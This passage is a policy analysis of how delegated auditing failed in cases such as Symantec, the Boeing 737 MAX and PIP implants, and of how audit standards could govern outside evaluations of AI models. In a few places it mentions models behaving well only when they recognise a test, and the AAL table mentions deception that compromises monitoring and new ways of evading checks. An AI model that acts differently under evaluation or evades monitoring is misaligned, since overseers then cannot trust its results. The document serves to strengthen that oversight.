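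Symantec allowed four partner firms to do these checks and issue certificates in its name, without marking which firm had issued them. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, published evidence that one partner, CrossCert in South Korea, had issued improper certificates. An investigation eventually confirmed 127. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recorded in *CA/Symantec Issues* that CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's own software. Symantec had no process for reviewing those overrides.

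Symantec explained in its incident report that its staff had not taken part in checking these certificates because CrossCert was an audited partner. But the audits had large gaps:

- CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, so the auditors did not cover everything it could issue. Symantec noticed only in 2017.
- Certisur, another partner, seems never to have had an audit against the industry's baseline rules for website certificates.
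- Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. A later audit found badly trained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems, but did not check the certificates it had already issued until the whole programme closed.

Only the fourth partner's audits appeared to be in order, apart from one that was late. Mozilla also observed that serious faults in a partner's audit did not lead the auditors to qualify Symantec's main audit, so someone who read only the main audit would have learned nothing about Certsuperior. Mozilla acknowledged that it had received audits of Symantec in 2015 that listed several violations, including missing audits for some outside partners, and had not objected.

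Outsiders were better than the auditors at finding improper certificates because many authorities record certificates in public logs that anyone can search. After Symantec admitted to issuing 23 improper test certificates, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reported finding more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164.

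In 2017 Symantec shut down the partner programme and began rechecking more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates. Mozilla considered this response swift and comprehensive, but by then the browser makers had lost confidence in Symantec. They agreed to phase out trust in its certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business. Mozilla describes no attack that used the improper certificates, so the change mainly harmed Symantec and the website owners who had to replace their certificates. The browser makers could punish Symantec without a lawsuit because websites can't use certificates that browsers reject.

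### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, including plans that covered new flight-control software called MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

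The FAA could have examined MCAS more closely, but it did not know how much there was to examine. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that employees doing the delegated work were independent enough.

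Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing for some of this ignorance in their *Final Committee Report*. They wrote that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have attracted more scrutiny from the FAA. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the outcome "catastrophic". No rule required Boeing to share that result.

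Both the watchdog and the companies' defenders could truthfully say that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The committee's staff concluded that the process must be at fault, since a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice in five months. Their report is partisan, but the watchdog's 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, also support that conclusion.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Most of the money was for airlines, and $500 million was for the families of the crash victims. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged. When the FAA recertified the 737 MAX in 2020, it made the findings of compliance itself instead of delegating them, as HSToday reported. Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification in December 2020.

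### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010.

European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors reviewed documents and procedures but did not test the implants. They announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. PIP's purchasing records could have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

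Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for failing to examine a medical device manufacturer's business records. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also accepted that the certification procedure exists to protect patients, but held that national law governs when a careless certifier must compensate them.

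National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. PIP was bankrupt by then, so the certifier was one of the few defendants left with money. A French criminal court had sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013. European rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers.

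### Who could see the evidence, and who paid

| Case | Who paid for the audit | What the party relying on it could see | Warnings before the harm | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Farms | The farm | Buyers could see problems listed in audit reports | Outbreaks in 2009 and 2010 at two other highly rated food companies | The farm, distributor, retailers and both audit firms, mostly through settlements |
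| Ali Enterprises | Normally the factory | RINA relied on its subcontractor's inspection, and SAAS did not know about the certificate | RI&CA's unusually high approval rate, according to Clean Clothes Campaign | Mainly KiK, with smaller sums from the factory's owners and a Pakistani public fund |
| Symantec | The partner firms | Symantec had the partners' audit reports and its own logs of overridden warnings | The 2015 test certificates and Certsuperior's bad audit | Symantec, and website owners who replaced certificates |
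| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, which employed the delegated staff | The FAA saw only part of what Boeing knew about MCAS | Boeing's simulator test, then the first crash | Boeing |
| PIP | PIP | TÜV Rheinland did not ask for purchasing records | An FDA warning to PIP in 2000 about another type of implant | TÜV Rheinland in some French cases; PIP was bankrupt |

*Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that private auditors had also given high ratings to a peanut processor and an egg producer shortly before investigators traced outbreaks to their products.

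At Jensen Farms and Symantec, somebody had written the problem down, but people higher up did not read it or did not act on it. More access would not have helped them much. At PIP and probably at Ali Enterprises, the company staged what the inspectors saw, so even a careful reading of their notes might have revealed nothing wrong. Detecting staging takes surprise visits or records that the company did not prepare for the inspection. The Boeing case had elements of both problems, because the FAA misunderstood some of the information it received and never received the rest.

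Who finally paid depended more on money and public exposure than on fault. KiK, Kroger and Walmart paid because shoppers knew them, although they had not carried out the faulty inspections. The auditors paid late, confidentially or not at all. An AI evaluator with a small budget might likewise pay little for a mistake, leaving the developer to cover most of the cost. That gives the developer a financial reason to check its contractors' work, but only if it expects somebody to trace the harm back to its model.

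### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In cases like these, we can't separate the effect of who pays the auditor from everything else that went wrong. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolates that effect much better. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

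Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Four things changed under the new system:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
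- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors wrote down whatever number would pass.

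The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. The factories also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory penalties.

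The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Central payment might do little without back-checks, for example. The experiment is still the best evidence that the usual arrangement, in which a company picks and pays its own auditor, can corrupt the results, and that a different arrangement can largely correct them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

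All the auditors in these cases had a written standard to apply, even if it was a poor one, but AI evaluators mostly lack one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for outside assessment as nascent. It also describes AI systems as less rigorously scrutinised than food supply chains, where auditing failed in the Jensen Farms case.

Without a standard, a lawsuit like those against Primus would be harder to win, because it is hard to show that an evaluator's work was inadequate. But a standard can also let an auditor ignore a danger. The Jensen Farms auditor followed his rules when he deducted nothing for the untreated water, and Boeing broke no rule when it did not disclose the simulator result. If AI developers and evaluators settled on a checklist too early, they could likewise ignore any risk it omitted.

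AI systems also change faster than a packing plant or an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or people start using it differently. RINA's defence was that the factory complied when inspectors saw it, and an AI auditor could often truthfully say the same about a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Factory certificates could use the same rule, but it is nearly essential for AI evaluations.

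Some of the lessons apply even without stable products or agreed standards. Readers need the findings as well as the score. The Singapore coffee company whose software ignored its grader's notes made much the same mistake as the melon buyers, and a system card that reports only a percentage makes it easy for readers to repeat it. A company that delegates a check also needs to examine some of the work directly. Symantec trusted CrossCert because auditors had visited it, and Anthropic trusted the test environments because Irregular had built them.

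Back-checking may be easier for AI evaluations. An inspector who returns to a factory measures a different day's emissions, but a second team can regrade exactly the same transcripts or rerun the same version of a model. Back-checking works best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether an attack succeeded, and less well for disputed ones, such as whether some financial advice is harmful.

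Surprise checks are also possible once a model is public. An evaluator can open an ordinary account, send the test requests without telling the developer, and compare the answers with those from the version the developer supplied. This would reveal if the developer had supplied a better-behaved version for the evaluation, like a factory that puts out fire extinguishers only on audit days. This check can't be used on models that a company uses only internally, and a model that recognises a test may behave well even if the developer doesn't know about the test.

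Gujarat's system of payment and assignment is harder to copy. Its auditors were largely interchangeable because they all took the same kinds of measurement, whereas a biosecurity laboratory can't replace a team that studies deception. Random assignment would be better suited to routine work, such as grading transcripts or attacking safeguards, where several firms offer similar services. Central payment would help contractors that depend on developers' fees, but it would change little for unpaid evaluators such as METR and Transluce unless somebody other than the developer also decided who gets access.

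The improvement in Gujarat also relied on a regulator that received the reports and could punish the worst polluters. An AI developer can receive an equally truthful report and release the model anyway. Symantec's case suggests that organizations other than government agencies could fill the regulator's role. The browser makers could penalize Symantec because every website needed their cooperation. Large customers or cloud providers might have similar power over an AI developer if they were willing to refuse a model whose evaluators had reported serious problems.

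## How can one party be made to answer for delegated work?

A multinational company may need auditors in a dozen countries, but its shareholders receive one audit opinion. Accountants therefore have detailed rules about what the firm signing the opinion must do about other firms' work. Testing laboratories and security auditors have similar rules. AI evaluators mostly don't, but they could borrow many of these rules with few changes.

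### One firm signs for everyone

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes auditing standards that many countries use. Its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) covers audits of companies that publish combined accounts for a parent and its subsidiaries. The "group auditor" may bring in "component auditors" to check particular subsidiaries, but one partner at the group auditor's firm remains "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard.

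Before the work starts, the partner must establish that each component auditor is competent, has enough time and will follow the rules on independence. If a component auditor isn't independent, the group auditor has to get the evidence some other way. During the audit, the group auditor pays most attention to areas where a serious error is most likely or where the conclusion depends on judgement. Afterwards, component auditors must report the significant errors they found, including any that the subsidiary has corrected. The group auditor then decides whether to read more of their files and whether the work needs supplementing.

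Under ISA 600, the group auditor also sets a lower error limit for each subsidiary than for the whole group, because small errors can add up. An AI evaluator could limit missed dangers in the same way. If the red-teamers miss 10% of dangerous behaviours and the grader misses 10% of what they find, together they miss 19%. An evaluator that wants at most a 10% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour could limit each to 5%, which brings the total to just under 10%.

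The signed audit opinion may not mention the component auditors unless the law requires it, in which case it must state that the mention does not reduce the signing firm's responsibility. This prevents the firm from deflecting blame, but it also means readers don't learn who did the work. American auditors file a separate document, Form AP, about certain participants in each audit, according to the rule's text on GovInfo. AI developers could likewise name everyone who contributed to a test in a separate document, without implying that the contributors share responsibility for the verdict.

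### Splitting the responsibility openly

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1206*, a lead auditor can rely on another firm's audit of a subsidiary without supervising that audit. The lead auditor's report must then name the other firm and disclose how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets or revenue. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the opinion on that subsidiary is "based solely on the report of" the other firm.

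The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed and has followed PCAOB standards. A lead auditor that doubts the firm's qualifications must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw. Even when the split is valid, the lead auditor must make sure somebody tests how the company combined the subsidiary's figures with the rest.

Auditors seldom divide responsibility this way (CPA Practice Advisor, 2022). In most shared audits, the lead auditor supervises the other firms, and recent changes have expanded that duty. The changes apply to fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2024 (Center for Audit Quality, 2024). They also cover longer chains, in which one outside firm can help the lead auditor check another's work.

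A system card that credits results to METR or Trajectory Labs looks a little like a divided audit, but it lacks most of the safeguards. Readers don't learn how much of the verdict rests on each contribution, and no regulator has licensed the contributors. Each contributor's share would also be hard to state. A subsidiary's part in an audit can be measured by its share of the company's assets, but a red team that sent 20% of the prompts may have supplied nearly all the useful evidence.

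### Leaving a supplier out

Technology companies often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines their controls over areas such as data security. When a company depends on a supplier, such as a cloud host, its managers choose how the report treats that supplier. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that under the "inclusive" method, the accountant tests both organisations and gives an opinion on both. Under the "carve-out" method, the report excludes the supplier's controls but lists the kinds of controls the supplier is supposed to have.

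METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) does not evaluate the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform METR uses to run its evaluations. This kind of exclusion is called a carve-out. The accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR's security controls were suitably designed, provided that Amazon also applied the controls METR was relying on. The gap may not matter much, because METR reviews other auditors' reports on Amazon at least once a year. As a Type 1 report, it covers only the design of controls on a single date, and it assesses the security of METR's platform, not the accuracy of METR's findings.

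Carve-outs are honest, but they can leave out what readers most need to know. An evaluator that carved out its automated grader would be telling readers that its conclusion holds if the grader is accurate, but not whether the grader is accurate. Accountants don't always allow this choice. In a broader type of cybersecurity examination, managers answer for every control in the company's programme, including those that third parties operate, according to a comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022).

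### What a testing laboratory must check

The *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) from IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory may outsource part of a test, but it must tell the customer which part and get the customer's approval. It must also set criteria for choosing the supplier, check that the service meets its requirements before using it, and keep monitoring the supplier's performance. It can't claim to meet the standard for work that it always outsources, which makes it harder for a reputable firm to put its name on work that others do.

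In the final report, the laboratory must mark any results that came from a supplier and identify the person who authorised the report. The laboratory is responsible for everything in the report except information from the customer, which it must also mark. If the customer supplied the sample, the laboratory must state that the results apply to the sample as received. An AI evaluator could similarly state that its results apply to the model version as received from the developer.

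### Applying the rules to one AI evaluation

Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator to test the claim that a new model won't give useful help with a poisoning. The evaluator hires a red-teaming firm to attack the model and rents an automated grader from a third company. The table adapts each set of rules to this case.

| Rules | Who signs | What the signer does about the red team | What the signer does about the grader |
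|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 600 | The lead evaluator, for everything | Vets the firm, directs its work and reviews its transcripts | Answers for the grader's errors |
| AS 1206 | The lead evaluator and the red-teaming firm, each for its own part | Confirms the firm's independence and qualifications, and discloses its name and share | Answers for the grader's errors, since software can't sign a report |
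| SOC 2, carve-out | The lead evaluator, for its own work only | States what it assumes the firm did | States what it assumes about accuracy |
| SOC 2, inclusive | The lead evaluator, for everything | Tests the firm's work too | Tests the grader too |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | A named person at the lead evaluator | Vets and monitors the firm, and marks its results | Validates the grader before use and again after any change that matters |

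ISA 600 seems the best model for a safety verdict, because a reader wants to know whether the model is dangerous and has no use for a set of separately guaranteed parts. Before signing, the lead evaluator would have to check:

- whether the red-teaming firm does other business with the developer, employs anyone who knows about poisons, and had enough time;
- whether the attacks covered every route in the threat model, including requests split across several conversations;
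- a sample of the attacks that failed, as well as those that succeeded;
- how well the grader recognises harm in this particular model's responses, using fresh human labels;
- who dismissed any of the grader's flags, and why.

The grader itself fits better under the laboratory rules for equipment, because software cannot declare a conflict of interest or lose a licence as a human auditor can. A laboratory must verify equipment before using it and record the software version. If the equipment starts giving questionable results, the laboratory must take it out of service and work out what the fault has affected. That last duty would be a considerable change for AI developers. A developer that discovered its grader misses harm in stories would have to correct any scores in its earlier system cards that depended on the grader.

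The accounting rules are written for cases where a company's managers write the accounts and an outsider gives an opinion on all of them. No outsider signs an opinion on the whole of an AI developer's system card. METR, Apollo and other outside evaluators are in effect component auditors without a group auditor. Until somebody takes that role, a developer could apply ISO/IEC 17025 to its own testing team, since the standard also covers laboratories inside larger organisations. The developer would still be judging its own model, but named employees would have to answer for the contractors' work.

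### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want an independent lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and reporting. They accept subcontracting and consortia because few organisations have all the skills needed to audit a leading developer. They also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

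| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss | When feasible, as predicted in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of one system and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas not sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
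| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The predictions for the upper two levels depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some evaluators had already worked at AAL-1 by January. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had several features of AAL-2 and showed that a developer can tolerate that much access. But METR examined a single question, so its work did not show that anyone can yet audit a whole company.

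The levels are useful for delegated work because they make the lead auditor responsible for combining the parts of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but cause harm once software connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. A red team that tested the chat and an evaluator that tested the tools could both be right while nobody tested the combination. AS 1206 addresses a similar problem by requiring somebody to test how the accounts fit together.

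A lead auditor might still be a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, citing evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing. This would be easy to adopt because it needs no new institution.

Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above California's $500 million threshold, though it would be a greater burden for a small laboratory that releases open-weight models. The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. METR had only about 30 staff in 2025, according to its SOC 2 report, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics as auditors and letting people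 who have recently left a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead the audit.

### Who would audit the auditors?

Shareholders don't see most of the evidence behind a company's audit, but they can place some trust in it because a regulator can inspect the auditor's files. ISA 600 requires those files to be good enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand what the firm did and why it reached its conclusions.

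Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The proposed non-profit body would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit. For confidential findings such as METR's at Anthropic, an inspector could check whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusion. The main danger is that the industry would come to control the body, so Brundage and colleagues recommend varied funding and a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing.

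The United States has no such body for AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raised the same question about the auditors under the White House Accord. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair.

Some legislators have started with accreditation. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut under which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations. The pilot is too new to have produced useful results. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. In Europe, the think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators and that public money help build the market.

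The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under the American schemes. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would pay for the mistake, while an ordinary auditor often would not. But insurers need a basis for setting prices, and Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

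### Rules that become box-ticking

Licensed auditors can still check the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law is one of the few compulsory AI audit schemes with a record, but lawmakers appear to have defined its scope too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT analysis, has since argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

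Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change as models do. This lets auditors use good judgement, but it also lets a developer look for an auditor whose methods suit it. A regulator that inspected finished audits could catch some of this, which is another reason to set one up before the checklists become too detailed.

Detailed guidance does exist for part of the work. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU belong to a network of government bodies that study AI testing. In July 2026 it published advice for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises evaluators to:

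- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because automation favours whatever a machine can easily score;
- compare the grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample;
- use the same rubrics and graders for all the models they compare;
- document each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

In the poisoning example, this advice would cover much of the work on the grader but not the red team, because the network left out adversarial testing, along with most tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. Keeping the same grader also does not guarantee a fair comparison, since its error rates can differ between models. The advice is voluntary, and an evaluator could follow all of it without anyone signing for the conclusion.

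### Records that let someone check the work

A provenance record shows who did each step and what they used. For the poisoning test, it might show that the red-teaming firm made 400 attacks on a particular version of the model, that a named version of the grader applied the fourth draft of the rubric, and that an employee dismissed nine of its flags. It would include the exact grader prompt and the threshold for calling a response harmful. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to record who performed each activity and who checked the data. It doesn't require them to publish the names, so a developer could keep its contractors' names private and still tell an investigator who had agreed to check the network.

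The record is of little use without the transcripts. Anthropic could find the January break-in months later because it had kept them. Confidentiality can be a reason not to keep them. METR's SOC 2 report lists short data retention among the methods METR has used to protect partners' sensitive information, and Brundage and colleagues want developers not to keep an auditor's test questions without permission, in case the developers train on them. If both sides delete their copies, nobody can repeat the grading. The evaluator could keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period, with a rule about who may open it.

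An evaluator can check people and graders while they work by planting test cases. Laboratories do this with blind samples, where the tester doesn't know the correct result. An evaluator could slip 20 responses that experts have judged harmful into a batch of transcripts. A grader that misses half of harmful responses would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching all 20, but one that misses a tenth would catch them all about 12% of the time. The evaluator could test a red team by giving it a copy of the model with a hidden weakness.

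Planted cases have worked well in research. Eiras and colleagues gave graders altered responses, which were effectively planted cases, and found that one grader missed every harmful one. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real failures, and a good score on 20 familiar examples can give false confidence about a new kind of harm.

In blind re-grading, a second team scores a random sample of real transcripts without knowing the first verdict or which model wrote the response. At ten minutes each, 300 transcripts would take 50 hours, which is feasible for any developer. The evaluator should draw most of the sample from responses that the grader passed. Someone independent of the red team could also decide which of its findings count, as Anthropic did for Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks.

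Re-checking has a mixed record with benchmarks. Second reviews of FrontierMath, for example, greatly underestimated its errors. Reviewers with the same training and instructions as the original ones can miss the same mistakes. For disputed harms, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how much disagreement it will accept. Otherwise, either side can dismiss an unwelcome result as a difference of opinion.

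### Paying evaluators from a common pool

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they test. AEF-1 rules out fees that depend on the findings, but the evaluator still hopes for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and they would not let the audited company pay at all at AAL-3.

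Developers could instead pay into a pool that hires the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. The Gujarat experiment tested central payment only together with other reforms, so a pool alone might achieve much less. If the pool were voluntary, a developer could also stop contributing after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would fix that but would need legislation. Whoever ran the pool would also need rules against favouring particular evaluators.

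### Liability and safe harbours

A lead evaluator that took responsibility for the whole evaluation, as ISA 600 requires of auditors, would be an obvious target for lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers and could face liability out of proportion to their fees. They might then refuse to assess the most dangerous systems, which most need an outside check. Auditors might also fear that a developer would sue them over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price.

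A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Researchers have wanted one for years. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* described a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting evaluators who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and follow established best practice. Developers could offer much of this protection without waiting for a law, through contracts in which they explicitly permit testing and promise not to retaliate.

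Safe harbours for evaluators are different from liability shields for developers that pass an audit. Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies some help in court but not complete protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. If the law protected the developer because it had hired an evaluator, and the evaluator because it had acted in good faith, a poisoning victim might have nobody to sue. A narrower rule could stop developers from suing evaluators over honest findings but still let victims sue an evaluator whose carelessness contributed to their injuries.

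### When the developer won't share the evidence

Some evidence is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. Companies considering a merger already handle this with "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for auditors. Software may eventually help too. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a tool that protects both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model, but they have tried it only on small systems that no customer uses.

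If these arrangements fail and a company's managers withhold so much that the auditor could not form an opinion, the auditing standard ISA 600 requires the auditor to decline the job or withdraw where the law allows it, and otherwise to state publicly that it can't give an opinion. Under that rule, Apollo could not sign an opinion about OpenAI's internal use of models after seeing only one part of one model's training. AI evaluators now tend to accept limited access and describe the limits. A developer can replace an evaluator that withdraws on its own with a less demanding one, but this would be harder if every accredited evaluator had to follow the same rule.
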